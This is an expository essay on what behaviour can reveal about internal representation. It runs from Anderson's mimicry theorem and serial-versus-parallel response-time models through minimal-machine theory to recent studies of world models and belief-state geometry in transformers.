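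He concluded that no experiment can test a claim about representation by itself. It can only test a representation together with the processes that use it. To prove this in general, he divided what goes on between stimulus and response into three kinds of process:

- Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal code, E(S).
- Transformation, T, turns one code into another.
- Decoding, D, turns a code into a response.

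Take an original theory with these processes and a rival that uses a different kind of code and its own encoding, E*. The rival can mimic the original if three conditions hold:

- A one-to-one map *f* leads from the original's codes to the rival's, so two different codes never become the same one.
- A machine could compute the inverse map, *f*⁻¹, which turns the rival's codes back into the original's.
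- The encodings correspond, which means that *f*⁻¹(E*(S)) = E(S) for every stimulus.

Under these conditions, the rival keeps every distinction between stimuli that the original keeps. Anderson then gave the rival the following processes for any code *y*:

T*(*y*) = *f*(T(*f*⁻¹(*y*))),
D*(*y*) = D(*f*⁻¹(*y*)).

Suppose the original theory is in state *x* and the rival is in the corresponding state *f*(*x*). T* turns *f*(*x*) back into *x*, applies T, and then applies *f* to the result, which gives *f*(T(*x*)). So the two theories are in corresponding states after every step, and at the end D* produces the same response as D.

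The rival predicts the same response times only if we also assume that it performs the three operations in T* in the time the original takes to perform the single operation in T.

Doubling a number illustrates the proof. The original machine stores 37 in decimal digits and doubles it to 74 by the usual method, with carrying. The rival stores 37 in binary, as 100101. Under Anderson's formula, the rival converts 100101 to 37, doubles that to 74, and converts 74 to 1001010. But a binary machine can get the same result by writing a 0 at the end, which is easier than doubling in decimal. The proof therefore shows only that a mimicking process exists, and the simplest one may be much shorter than the one the formula gives. Anderson made the same point so that readers would not conclude that every mimic must be roundabout.

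### Turning a letter upright

In 1973 Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people letters at various angles and asked whether each was a normal letter or its mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they had to rotate a mental image of it before answering.

Anderson wrote a picture model and a propositional model of this task. The picture model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares. It rotates the grid by a small angle in each unit of time and, once the letter is upright, compares the grid with a stored one. The propositional model describes an R as six line segments, with propositions that give their lengths, the angles between them and the letter's orientation. According to the formula for T*, this model should draw the grid from the propositions, rotate it and describe the result in propositions again. These steps only change the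 angles that give the orientation, so the model can instead change those angles directly, by a small amount in each unit of time. Both models need twice as many steps to turn a letter through 120 degrees as through 60.

Anderson was right that changing a stored angle in small steps is no more arbitrary than rotating a grid in small steps. A model could replace 120 with 0 at once, but a program could also calculate where every filled square of the grid will end up after a turn of any size, without computing the positions in between. The response times support the assumption that people turn the letter gradually, but they can't be used to determine whether people represent it as a grid or with a stored angle.

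In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected its assumption that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. This assumption does restrict the theorem. If one theory holds that people remember only the sentence "The cat is on the chair", and another that they remember a picture, no one-to-one function relates the two, because many pictures fit the sentence. Only people who remember the picture could say which way the cat was facing. However, a propositional theorist can add a proposition about the cat's direction. Anderson assumed both sides accepted that propositions can express all the information in a picture.

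Hayes-Roth also argued that different representations can produce qualitatively different performance, and that analog models of imagery seem to differ from others in this way. In an analog model of rotation, the image passes through all the positions in between, as a physical object would. Cooper had found evidence of this in 1976. While people were mentally turning a shape, she showed them a test shape, and they answered fastest when it appeared at the angle their image should have reached. This is good evidence of intermediate states, but Anderson's propositional model also has them, since its stored angles pass through the same values.

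### Contrived and costly mimics

Pylyshyn had criticised the argument in 1979, and he returned to it in a talk, *Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988), where he distinguished what a claim means from how anyone could test it. A claim that people use one process and not another may be true even if nobody has yet devised the right experiment. He called two theories weakly equivalent if they specify different mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour. Strong equivalence also requires the theories to agree on how the system arrives at its behaviour and which states it goes through.

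Anderson, by contrast, shared the feeling that the distinction between two models becomes almost meaningless when their operations correspond step by step. The doubling machines count against this view because one carries digits and the other writes a 0 at the end, and an engineer who opened them could see the difference regardless of their outputs.

Pylyshyn added that psychologists wouldn't accept two theories as equivalent just because both produced the same list of responses and times. If the times came from an equation in one theory and followed from the number of operations in the other, psychologists would prefer the second. This is a good reason to reject theories contrived to match the data, such as one in which people look up every answer in a table and then wait as long as a calculation would have taken. But it doesn't help us choose between the two models of letter rotation, because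 in both the time follows from the number of small turns.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* concludes that when rival programs produce the same behaviour, any evidence favouring one of them must be indirect evidence about the states between input and output. It reports that Pylyshyn regards "relative complexity evidence", such as response times, as the main kind available.

Anderson's conditions require that a machine could compute the maps, but set no limit on how long it takes, so some mimics that meet them are too slow to be believable. Suppose the original theory stores numbers as decimal digits and the mimic stores them as prime factors. To add 1 to 35, the mimic has to multiply 5 by 7, add 1, and factor 36 into 2 × 2 × 3 × 3. The factors of 35 don't help it factor 36. With two-digit numbers, the delay might be too short to notice. But no published method lets an ordinary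 computer factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in any practical time, while a decimal machine can add 1 to a number that long almost at once.

Anderson gave two arguments for assuming that a mimic could work faster. He said that psychologists didn't know enough about the brain to rule it out, and that a simpler process than the formula usually turns up. The first argument is weak in an extreme case like factoring. The second is stronger, but someone has to find the simpler process in each case, as he did for letters.

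*Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979) was Anderson's response to Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn. In his original article, he had already accepted that parsimony and efficiency could be evidence for one theory over another when behaviour alone could not. One of his examples was an experiment by Cooper and Peter Podgorny, in which people recognised polygons with 6 to 24 corners and were as quick with the complicated ones as with the simple ones. If complexity slows people down when they match verbal material but not shapes, anyone proposing a single propositional code must claim that people hold back some of their capacity when they deal with words. Anderson called this "outrageously inefficient". He doubted the experiment, though, because the non-matching shapes shown for complicated polygons had more altered corners, so people could reject them after remembering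 a smaller share of the shape.

Parsimony favours a single code, because the same psychological laws can then cover everything a person knows, but efficiency may favour several. The programmers who developed the language INTERLISP found it worthwhile to store tables and text in separate formats. Lists could have held the same information, but would have been much less efficient. By analogy, a brain might work best with separate codes for visual, verbal and abstract information. Anderson thought that research of this kind might establish whether there is more than one code, but not whether one of them is pictorial.

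He expected that only decisive physiological data could settle the question. Hauk and Tschentscher (2013) warn in *The Body of Evidence* that brain measurements have the same problem in principle, because they also reflect representations and processes together.

Anderson advised building a model that accounts for the known results, without worrying about distinguishing it from every possible rival. An experiment can still refute such a model, and when it does, it also refutes every model that mimics it. An experimenter can therefore rule out a large class of theories without being able to choose among the theories in the class that survives.

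### One after another or all at once

Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, notes mimicry theorems showing that serial and parallel models can predict the same behaviour, as can models using symbolic and spatial codes. This makes it harder to choose between general designs for a mind by comparing their response times and errors with people's.

The question of whether people search memory one item at a time or all at once became prominent after Saul Sternberg's experiments in 1966. People memorised up to six digits and then said whether a test digit was among them. Each additional digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, and Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered ones in turn. Townsend showed in the 1970s that a parallel process could produce the same increase.

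Suppose a person has to identify two letters and responds after identifying both. In a parallel process, work on both letters starts at the same time, and each finishes at random at a rate of 10 per second, so an unfinished letter has about a 1 per cent chance of finishing in the next millisecond, however long it has already taken. One letter alone would take 100 ms on average. With two in progress, the combined rate is 20 per second, so the first takes 50 ms on average. The remaining letter's chance of finishing in each millisecond is still about 1 per cent, so it takes another 100 ms on average.

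Now consider a serial process that picks one letter at random, identifies it at a rate of 20 per second, and then identifies the other at a rate of 10 per second. It also takes an average of 50 ms and then another 100 ms. The two processes agree on more than the averages. In the parallel process, the chance that both letters are finished by time *t*, in seconds, is

(1 − e^(−10*t*))².

For a stage with a rate of 20 followed by a stage with a rate of 10, the chance is

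1 − 2e^(−10*t*) + e^(−20*t*),

which is the same expression multiplied out. After 100 ms, for example, each process has finished both letters in 40 per cent of trials. Each letter is also equally likely to finish first in either process. No number of trials with the same two letters could tell the processes apart.

A trial with a single letter might help distinguish the two processes. The parallel process needs 100 ms for one letter. To match it, the serial process would have to work at a rate of 10 per second when there is one letter but start at 20 per second when there are two. We could reasonably call such a serial process contrived, because it speeds up when there are more letters.

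But a parallel process can mimic a serial one in a way that looks natural. A serial process with a steady rate of 20 letters per second takes 50 ms for each letter. A parallel process with a fixed capacity of 20 letters per second completes letters at the same steady rate if it divides its capacity equally between two letters and gives all of it to the remaining letter once the other is finished. With a capacity of one completion every 38 ms, such a process reproduces the increase of 38 ms per digit that Sternberg found, for any number of digits.

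### Slowing one component at a time

Experimenters can distinguish some serial models from parallel ones by slowing each component without affecting the others. Sternberg used this idea in 1969 to look for successive stages of processing, and Townsend and Nozawa developed it in 1995 to compare serial and parallel models.

Suppose people identify a faintly printed letter at half the normal speed. An experimenter shows them two letters at a time, using a factorial design, which includes every combination: both letters dark, only the left one faint, only the right one faint, and both faint. The interaction is the average time with both faint, minus the averages with only the left and only the right faint, plus the average with neither faint. It is zero if making one letter faint adds the same amount of time whether or not the other is faint.

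The parallel and serial processes that matched exactly for dark letters now give different averages:

| | Neither faint | One faint | Both faint | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, each letter at 10 per second | 150 ms | 233 ms | 300 ms | −17 ms |
| Serial, at 20 and then 10 per second | 150 ms | 225 ms | 300 ms | 0 ms |

In the serial process, a faint letter adds 50 ms if it comes first and 100 ms if it comes second, or 75 ms on average, and a second faint letter adds another 75 ms. In the parallel process, the person has to wait for the slower letter. A second faint letter therefore adds less than the first, because part of its delay passes during the same wait.

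The negative interaction doesn't depend on these particular rates. Let *A* be the chance that the person has identified the left letter by a given moment when it is dark, and *a* the smaller chance when it is faint. Let *B* and *b* be the corresponding chances for the right letter. If the letters are processed independently, we get the chance that both are finished by multiplying. The interaction of these chances is

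*ab* − *aB* − *Ab* + *AB* = (*A* − *a*)(*B* − *b*),

which can't be negative. A higher chance of having finished means a shorter time, so the interaction in the average times can't be positive.

The experimenter also has to know when people stop. If they can respond as soon as they have identified either letter, the averages for the parallel process are 50, 67 and 100 ms, and the interaction is +17 ms. For the serial process they are 50, 75 and 100 ms, and the interaction is still zero.

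All this relies on selective influence, the assumption that printing the left letter faintly changes only the time needed for that letter. Evans's test of losing words one at a time needs a similar assumption, that damage to one state leaves the others intact. Selective influence could easily fail here, because a faint letter may be harder to read beside a dark one than beside another faint one. If this contrast adds 8 ms to the serial process whenever exactly one letter is faint, the average times become 150, 233 and 300 ms, and the experimenter will mistake the serial process for the parallel one. To check, the experimenter could ask people to identify only the faint letter and see whether the darkness of its neighbour affects how long they take.

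Shared capacity causes the opposite mistake, in which a parallel process is taken for a serial one. Suppose a parallel system does a fixed amount of work per second, and a faint letter requires twice as much work as a dark one. The time to finish both letters is then the total work divided by the rate, however the system divides its effort between them. Each faint letter adds the same amount of time whether or not the other letter is faint, so the interaction is zero, as in a serial process. Making one letter faint adds work only for that letter, but it also changes when the other letter receives the full capacity, so the finishing times are not independent. A zero interaction is therefore evidence against independent parallel processing, but not against parallel processing in general.

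### Block's machine and the objection from its size

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a stored table. He used it to criticise the proposal, inspired by Alan Turing's test, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types. He defended what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it.

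The table is a list of whole conversations in which the machine's part makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next one. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth. Each reply depends on everything said so far, so the machine can return to an earlier topic or correct a misunderstanding. The programmers could also add delays to match a person's response times.

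The obvious objection is that the table is too big. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a judge could type 10⁸¹ possible 27-word inputs, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Leaving out unlikely remarks doesn't help much. If only ten words are plausible at each point, there are still 10⁸¹ possible inputs after 81 words, or about two minutes of typing.

Block needed only a conceivable machine, so the machine's size doesn't rescue the definition as it stands. Someone could amend the definition to require that the system converse sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. But Block regarded this as conceding psychologism, because how a system stores its replies is a fact about its internal processing, not its behaviour.

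He was right about the definition, but conceding this matters less when we want to infer a real system's internal workings from its outputs. The inference then needs a premise about the system's resources, which we can often establish without knowing how the system works. For example, a language model with eight billion 16-bit weights fits in a file of 16 gigabytes, or 128 billion bits. Four words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form a trillion sequences, so the file couldn't hold even one separate bit for each. If the model replies sensibly across a range of inputs that large, it can't be looking up a separate reply to each one.

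A different kind of limit ruled out the perceptron, an early neural network that adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold. People can learn categories such as "red or square, but not both", but a perceptron provably can't, whatever its weights. Varma cites the perceptron as an exception to the rule that cognitive theories are hard to eliminate by experiment.

Limits on human capacity are harder to establish. *A framework for building cognitive process models* describes a common distinction between "as-if" models, which ignore these limits and may include complex computations, and process models, which assume simpler operations that stay within them. A psychologist can use this distinction to reject a model that predicts the same behaviour but would require an enormous memory or impossible speed. But the psychologist needs separate evidence for the limit. If they choose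 a capacity of 20 letters per second because it fits the response times, they can't also use those times as evidence that the capacity is fixed.

A system's resource limits can rule out a complete lookup table without showing what the system uses instead. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for a pocket calculator to store, so one that adds them correctly doesn't look up each sum. It might add the decimal digits directly, convert the numbers to binary first, or combine entries from a small table of one-digit sums.

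## What a full record of behaviour fixes: minimal machines and world models

A complete record of a calculator's outputs determines its minimal machine, the one with the fewest states that would give the same answers, but outputs alone can't show how the calculator adds. Researchers have used this fact to test whether neural networks learn the structure of a city or a board game from sequences of moves.

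### When two histories share a state

Suppose a machine reads a string of *a*'s and *b*'s one letter at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the next letter. It accepts a string if the number of *a*'s is divisible by three and rejects it otherwise. It accepts *aaa*, *abaab* and the empty string, because zero is divisible by three.

In the late 1950s the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed how to work out the number of states such a machine needs. They compared histories, the strings the machine has read so far. Two histories can share a state if every continuation leads to the same verdict after both. If some continuation leads to different verdicts, the histories must leave the machine in different states, because the same continuation read from the same state always leads to the same verdict.

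Three histories and three continuations are enough for the example:

| History | No further letters | Then *a* | Then *aa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | reject |
| *a* | reject | reject | accept |
| *aa* | reject | accept | reject |

No two rows are the same, so the machine needs at least three states. Three are also enough, because the verdicts depend only on the remainder when we divide the number of *a*'s by three. Every longer history has the same remainder as one of the three in the table.

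All correct machines with three states are identical except for the names of their states. Each state has to correspond to one remainder, and reading an *a* in the state for remainder 1 has to lead to the state for remainder 2. In general, histories fall into classes according to which continuations complete them, and the minimal machine has one state for each class. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine is correct. For example, no finite machine can accept exactly the strings with as many *a*'s as *b*'s, since *b* completes *a* but not *aa*, *bb* completes *aa* but not *aaa*, and so on.

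### A machine that counts to six

A larger machine can behave in exactly the same way if it counts *a*'s from 0 to 5, returns to 0 at the sixth, and accepts when the count is 0 or 3. It gives the right verdict on every string, but its state also shows whether the number of *a*'s is even or odd. Its outputs never reveal this parity, because counts that differ by 3, such as 1 and 4, have opposite parity but lead to the same verdict after every continuation.

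This machine carries the parity but doesn't use it, so the machine doesn't represent parity. Changing the count from 1 to 4 changes the parity but none of the later verdicts.

A different machine gives the same verdicts but does use the parity. One of its memory cells holds the parity. The other holds the remainder if the parity is even, and 2 minus the remainder if the parity is odd. Before any letters arrive, the cells hold "even" and 0, and the machine accepts. If an engineer then changes "even" to "odd", the machine decodes the second cell's 0 as a remainder of 2 and wrongly rejects. We therefore can't tell from a full record of normal outputs whether a system represents the parity.

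We can infer from the recorded outputs that the state of each of these machines determines the remainder after division by three. Such a machine can make more distinctions than the minimal machine, but never fewer. The outputs don't determine the format of that state, however. A machine could store the entire string and count the *a*'s only when someone asks for a verdict. Its state would determine the remainder, but no part of it would hold the remainder until it had counted.

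Whether the minimal machine is unique depends on the kind of machine. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible moves for the same letter, and it accepts a string if any sequence of moves leads to acceptance. Two nondeterministic machines can accept the same strings and both be as small as possible, yet have different structures.

To conclude that a real system has only the minimal machine's states, we have to assume that the system is minimal. Sometimes there is reason to expect this, such as when the system has very little memory. But an engineer may add redundant states to detect faults, and a trained neural network may keep information that it doesn't need. It is sensible to prefer the smallest machine as a description, but that preference isn't evidence that the system is that small.

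### Finite experiments and the number of states

Nobody can record infinitely many outputs, and Edward Moore showed in "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) that no finite experiment can identify a machine unless the experimenter already knows something about it. For example, someone who has tested every string of up to ten letters can't rule out a machine that gives the right verdicts on those strings and accepts every longer one. This machine needs extra states to count the letters it has read, so a limit on the number of states would rule it out.

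Suppose we know that the machine has at most six states, and we want to check whether it always behaves like the three-state machine. Testing the 255 strings of up to seven letters, including the empty string, is enough. To see why, we put the two machines' states, at most nine in total, into two groups, those that accept and those that reject. Then we split a group whenever the next letter takes some of its members to one group and some to another. Each round of splitting adds at least one group, and nine states can form at most nine groups, so there are at most seven rounds. Any difference in behaviour must therefore show up within seven letters.

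This method soon becomes impractical. With a limit of 100 states, we would have to test strings of up to 101 letters, and there are about 5 × 10³⁰ of them.

Moore also described a machine in which an observer can tell any two states apart, but no single run can reveal which state the machine started in. An input that distinguishes some of the states sends others to the same state, so the difference between them is lost. To find the starting state, an observer needs several copies of the machine or a way to reset it. Researchers can reset a language model by starting it again from the same text, but they can't return a person to the state they were in before a question.

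In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an efficient procedure for finding the minimal machine. A learner asks a teacher whether the machine accepts particular strings and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher gives a string on which it fails.

In the example, the learner first finds that the machine accepts the empty string and *b*, and rejects *a*, *aa* and *ab*. Two states can account for this, so the learner proposes a two-state machine that rejects every string containing an *a*. The teacher replies with a counterexample, *aaa*, which the true machine accepts. This shows that *a* and *aa* lead to different states, because adding an *a* to each gives *aa*, which the machine rejects, and *aaa*, which it accepts. The learner's next proposal has three states and is correct. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number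 of states and the length of the teacher's counterexamples.

Angluin's procedure always returns the smallest machine that fits the behaviour, so it still returns three states when the teacher answers for the machine that counts to six. With a brain or a neural network, no teacher can confirm that a proposed machine is correct, so researchers have to test a sample of inputs instead. They can then conclude only that the proposal is probably right for most inputs of the same kind.

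### Linear systems and changes of basis

A similar result holds for linear systems, whose internal state is a list of numbers that changes by fixed multiplications and additions. Rudolf Kalman showed in the early 1960s that a full record of inputs and outputs determines the smallest such system, except for a change of basis. A change of basis replaces the numbers in the state with an equal number of combinations of them, from which the originals can be calculated.

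Suppose a system tracks a trolley. It stores the position *p* and the velocity *v*, receives a push *u* at each step, and outputs the position:

*p*′ = *p* + *v*,
*v*′ = *v* + *u*.

Another system stores the position and the next position, *q* = *p* + *v*:

*p*′ = *q*,
*q*′ = 2*q* − *p* + *u*.

The two systems output the same positions after every series of pushes if they start from corresponding states. One stores velocity and the other doesn't, although we can calculate it in the second as *q* − *p*. The outputs show that the system needs two numbers and what it must be able to calculate from them, but not which two it stores. They therefore identify the internal state only up to a change of basis or, for finite machines, a renaming of states. In both cases this holds only if the system is minimal, since a linear system could also store a third number that never affects the output.

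### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Researchers usually tested whether a network had learned the rules of a game by checking that the moves it predicted were legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that a network can pass this test without keeping track of anything. They imagined a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives the seven columns equal probability predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Most pairs of positions allow the same next moves, and only a sequence of moves long enough to fill a column can distinguish them.

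They then applied Myhill and Nerode's idea to transformers, the type of network used in most language models. The training data consisted of routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, based on the starting points and destinations of real taxi rides. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and the direction of every move. The legal continuations depend on the current intersection and the destination, so the true machine has about 21 million states.

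The researchers trained networks on three sets of routes: shortest paths (2.9 million routes), shortest paths after random changes to the lengths of the streets (31 million), and random walks (91 million). The networks' routes between pairs of places that were not in the training data were valid 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

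Two further tests gave very different results:

- Compression. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations. A network loses marks if it allows a continuation after one but not the other.
- Distinction. Two routes that lead to different states should allow different continuations. Precision is the share of the differences implied by the network that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the network picks up.

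| Training routes | Legal next move | Intersection identified by a probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The true map would score 1 on every test of compression and distinction. The figures for legal moves are rounded, and no network was perfect. Vafa and colleagues proved that a network that perfectly predicts the legal moves after every possible route has recovered the true machine, but a network that predicts them almost perfectly may not be close to recovering it.

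They also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that the network trained on random walks produced. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added others only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the map was much closer to the real one.

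The errors had practical consequences when the networks had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the moves with the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the network trained on shortest paths completed 66 per cent of its routes. When they replaced 10 per cent, it completed 6 per cent. The network trained on random walks still completed 51 per cent of its routes when they replaced three-quarters of its moves.

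Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to settle the seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

These failures are good evidence about what the networks compute. If a network treats two histories from the same class differently, it does not compute the function defined by the true map. The failures are less clear evidence about what the network represents internally. The probe identified the current intersection in over 90 per cent of cases, so the activations carried information about location even in networks with very poor scores. But a world model must also represent how locations change. The networks may have lacked a coherent map, or had one but not used it consistently.

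### Planetary orbits

A network's outputs on one task may not reveal everything it could do with what it has learned. The machine with three states and the machine that counts to six give the same outputs, but the second is much easier to adapt. An engineer who wanted to know whether the number of *a*'s is even would have to add states to the first machine, but would only have to change the output rule of the second.

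Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, based a test on this difference. They trained a network a little further on small datasets whose answers depended only on the true state of the world, then checked its answers to new inputs. If the network had learned the state, it should give the same answers to inputs with the same state, and usually different answers to inputs with different states.

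Their main example was a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving round a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it on 1 per cent of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a formula-searching program to summarise its answers. For five different samples, the program found five different laws, some of which made the force depend on one mass and not on distance. When a predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

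This result shows that predicting orbits accurately does not guarantee that a network will readily use Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that set out to explain the failure, contrasts the geometric patterns Kepler used to predict orbits with the forces Newton used to explain them, and calls only Newton's account a world model. But the two accounts predict nearly the same orbits, so training a network only to predict positions does little to favour Newton's forces.

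Part of the test also requires information that orbits barely contain. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass has almost no effect on its path, so a minimal predictor of orbits could leave the mass out, even though the force depends on it. This could explain some of the errors across solar systems, but not the errors along a single orbit, where the masses are constant and the force varies only with the distance and direction of the sun.

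Vafa and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but often allowed the same legal next moves as the correct board. On other new tasks, the networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same next moves. These results suggest that the networks had grouped game histories by which next moves were legal, whereas the minimal machine groups them by all possible continuations.

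### World models extracted from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone with access to a sufficiently general agent's policy can work out how the agent's environment behaves. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals, and its policy is the rule that determines each action from the goal and what has happened so far. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see them and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between them don't change.

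We give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and each push has a 70 per cent chance of opening it. We ask the robot to make the door open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times in 100 pushes, and to show by its first action which goal it has chosen. If *k* is 50, a competent robot will aim for more than *k*, and if *k* is 90, for at most *k*. Its choice changes when *k* is close to 70, so we can infer the probability without watching the door.

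The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* the estimate from the agent's choices. If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible chance, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for goals with 51 steps and 0.033 for goals with 501. So an agent that succeeds at longer goals reveals its environment more precisely. For rare events, however, the error can be large relative to the probability.

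Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A second theorem shows that if an optimal agent pursues only immediate results, its policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

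The observer has to know the agent's goals and have reason to think it competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is not competent at the goals in question, a different model of the environment can make the same policy look competent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they see only in part. It also notes that if all states look the same to an agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case an observer cannot recover them from the policy.

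### Extractable from behaviour and represented inside

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They use "world model" for any sufficiently accurate estimate of the transition probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous, and that we can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world model. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, on agents that adapt to changes in their environment, likewise doesn't establish how the agent represents the model, or whether it represents it at all.

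Two robots can make the same choices in different ways. One stores 0.7 as the probability that the door opens and uses it to calculate which goal to pursue. The other looks up the right choice in a table, which its programmer worked out in advance for every goal and every history. The extraction procedure gives the same answer for both robots because their choices are the same. But in the second robot, no single state stands for the probability, and changing one entry in the table alters only one choice.

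In a loose sense, the second robot's table as a whole represents the probability, because its entries jointly carry the information and the robot uses them to choose. But representation in this sense doesn't support the predictions we would make about the first robot. If the door becomes stiffer, the first robot can correct all its choices by changing one number, while the second has to change many entries. With very many goals, resource limits rule out a complete table, but an agent could still use shortcuts that work for whole groups of goals instead of storing probabilities.

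*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) states that the extraction requires knowing that the policy performs well. Without that knowledge, the observer could not infer from the robot's choice which event is more likely. Richens and colleagues make a related point about older theorems, which assign beliefs and goals to anyone whose choices are consistent. Those theorems might let us assign a world model even to an agent that acts completely at random and has learned nothing. Their own result does better because the extracted probabilities must be approximately true of the environment. It therefore gives good evidence that training has fitted the agent to its environment, but weak evidence about what form that fit takes inside the agent.

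The argument from minimal machines supports a different conclusion, that a machine must be in different states after two histories it has to treat differently. The probability that a door opens doesn't depend on the history, so the agent may store it permanently, for example in a network's weights. A probe that compares activations from the same environment may then find no variation to read.

### From the source of the data to a network's activations

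Even the conclusion about histories is weak for a transformer. The model can use all the earlier text in its context window, so two different histories give it different information. It could put off computing which class a history belongs to until its output depends on the answer. Researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether it computes the class earlier, and in what form it represents the class.

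In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started with the source of the training data. They worked out what an ideal predictor of that source would have to keep track of, trained a transformer on its data, and looked for that structure inside the transformer. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a later study of this kind, contrasts this approach with inferring an unknown world model from behaviour.

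The sources were hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One simple example emits 0, then 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats this cycle. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point doesn't know which of the three steps comes next. Their belief state is the set of probabilities they should assign to the hidden states, given the tokens so far. If **η** is the belief state written as a row of probabilities, and the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting the token *x* while moving from each hidden state to each other one, the new belief state after *x* is

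**η**′ = **η***T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (**η***T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries. Dividing by this total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of ⅓ for each step. After seeing 0 and then 1, they know the random step comes next. After 1 and then 0, the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But if it is 0, the token after that must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The two histories therefore give the same probabilities for the next token but not for longer continuations. Myhill and Nerode's idea applies here with probabilities in place of accept-or-reject verdicts, so two histories share a state if every continuation has the same probability after both.

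With three hidden states, we can draw every belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For a source called Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on tokens from Mess3 and used linear regression to find the flat projection of its 64-dimensional activations that best matched the belief states. The projection closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and still appeared when they fitted the projection to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs, the projected points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the regression had not simply imposed the pattern.

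In Mess3, a linear calculation can recover the belief state from the next-token probabilities, so the activations might represent only those probabilities. Another source, RRXOR, avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. It emits two random bits, followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. Distances between the points found in the network accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between belief states, but only 31 per cent of that in distances between next-token predictions. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

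This linear geometry is an empirical finding about trained networks, not a requirement of the theory. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same stream of tokens, so Shai and colleagues used the minimal one. They also cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves the RRXOR task perfectly, but its activations don't represent the belief states linearly, so good prediction doesn't guarantee the geometry. Shai and colleagues had not yet tested whether trained networks use it.

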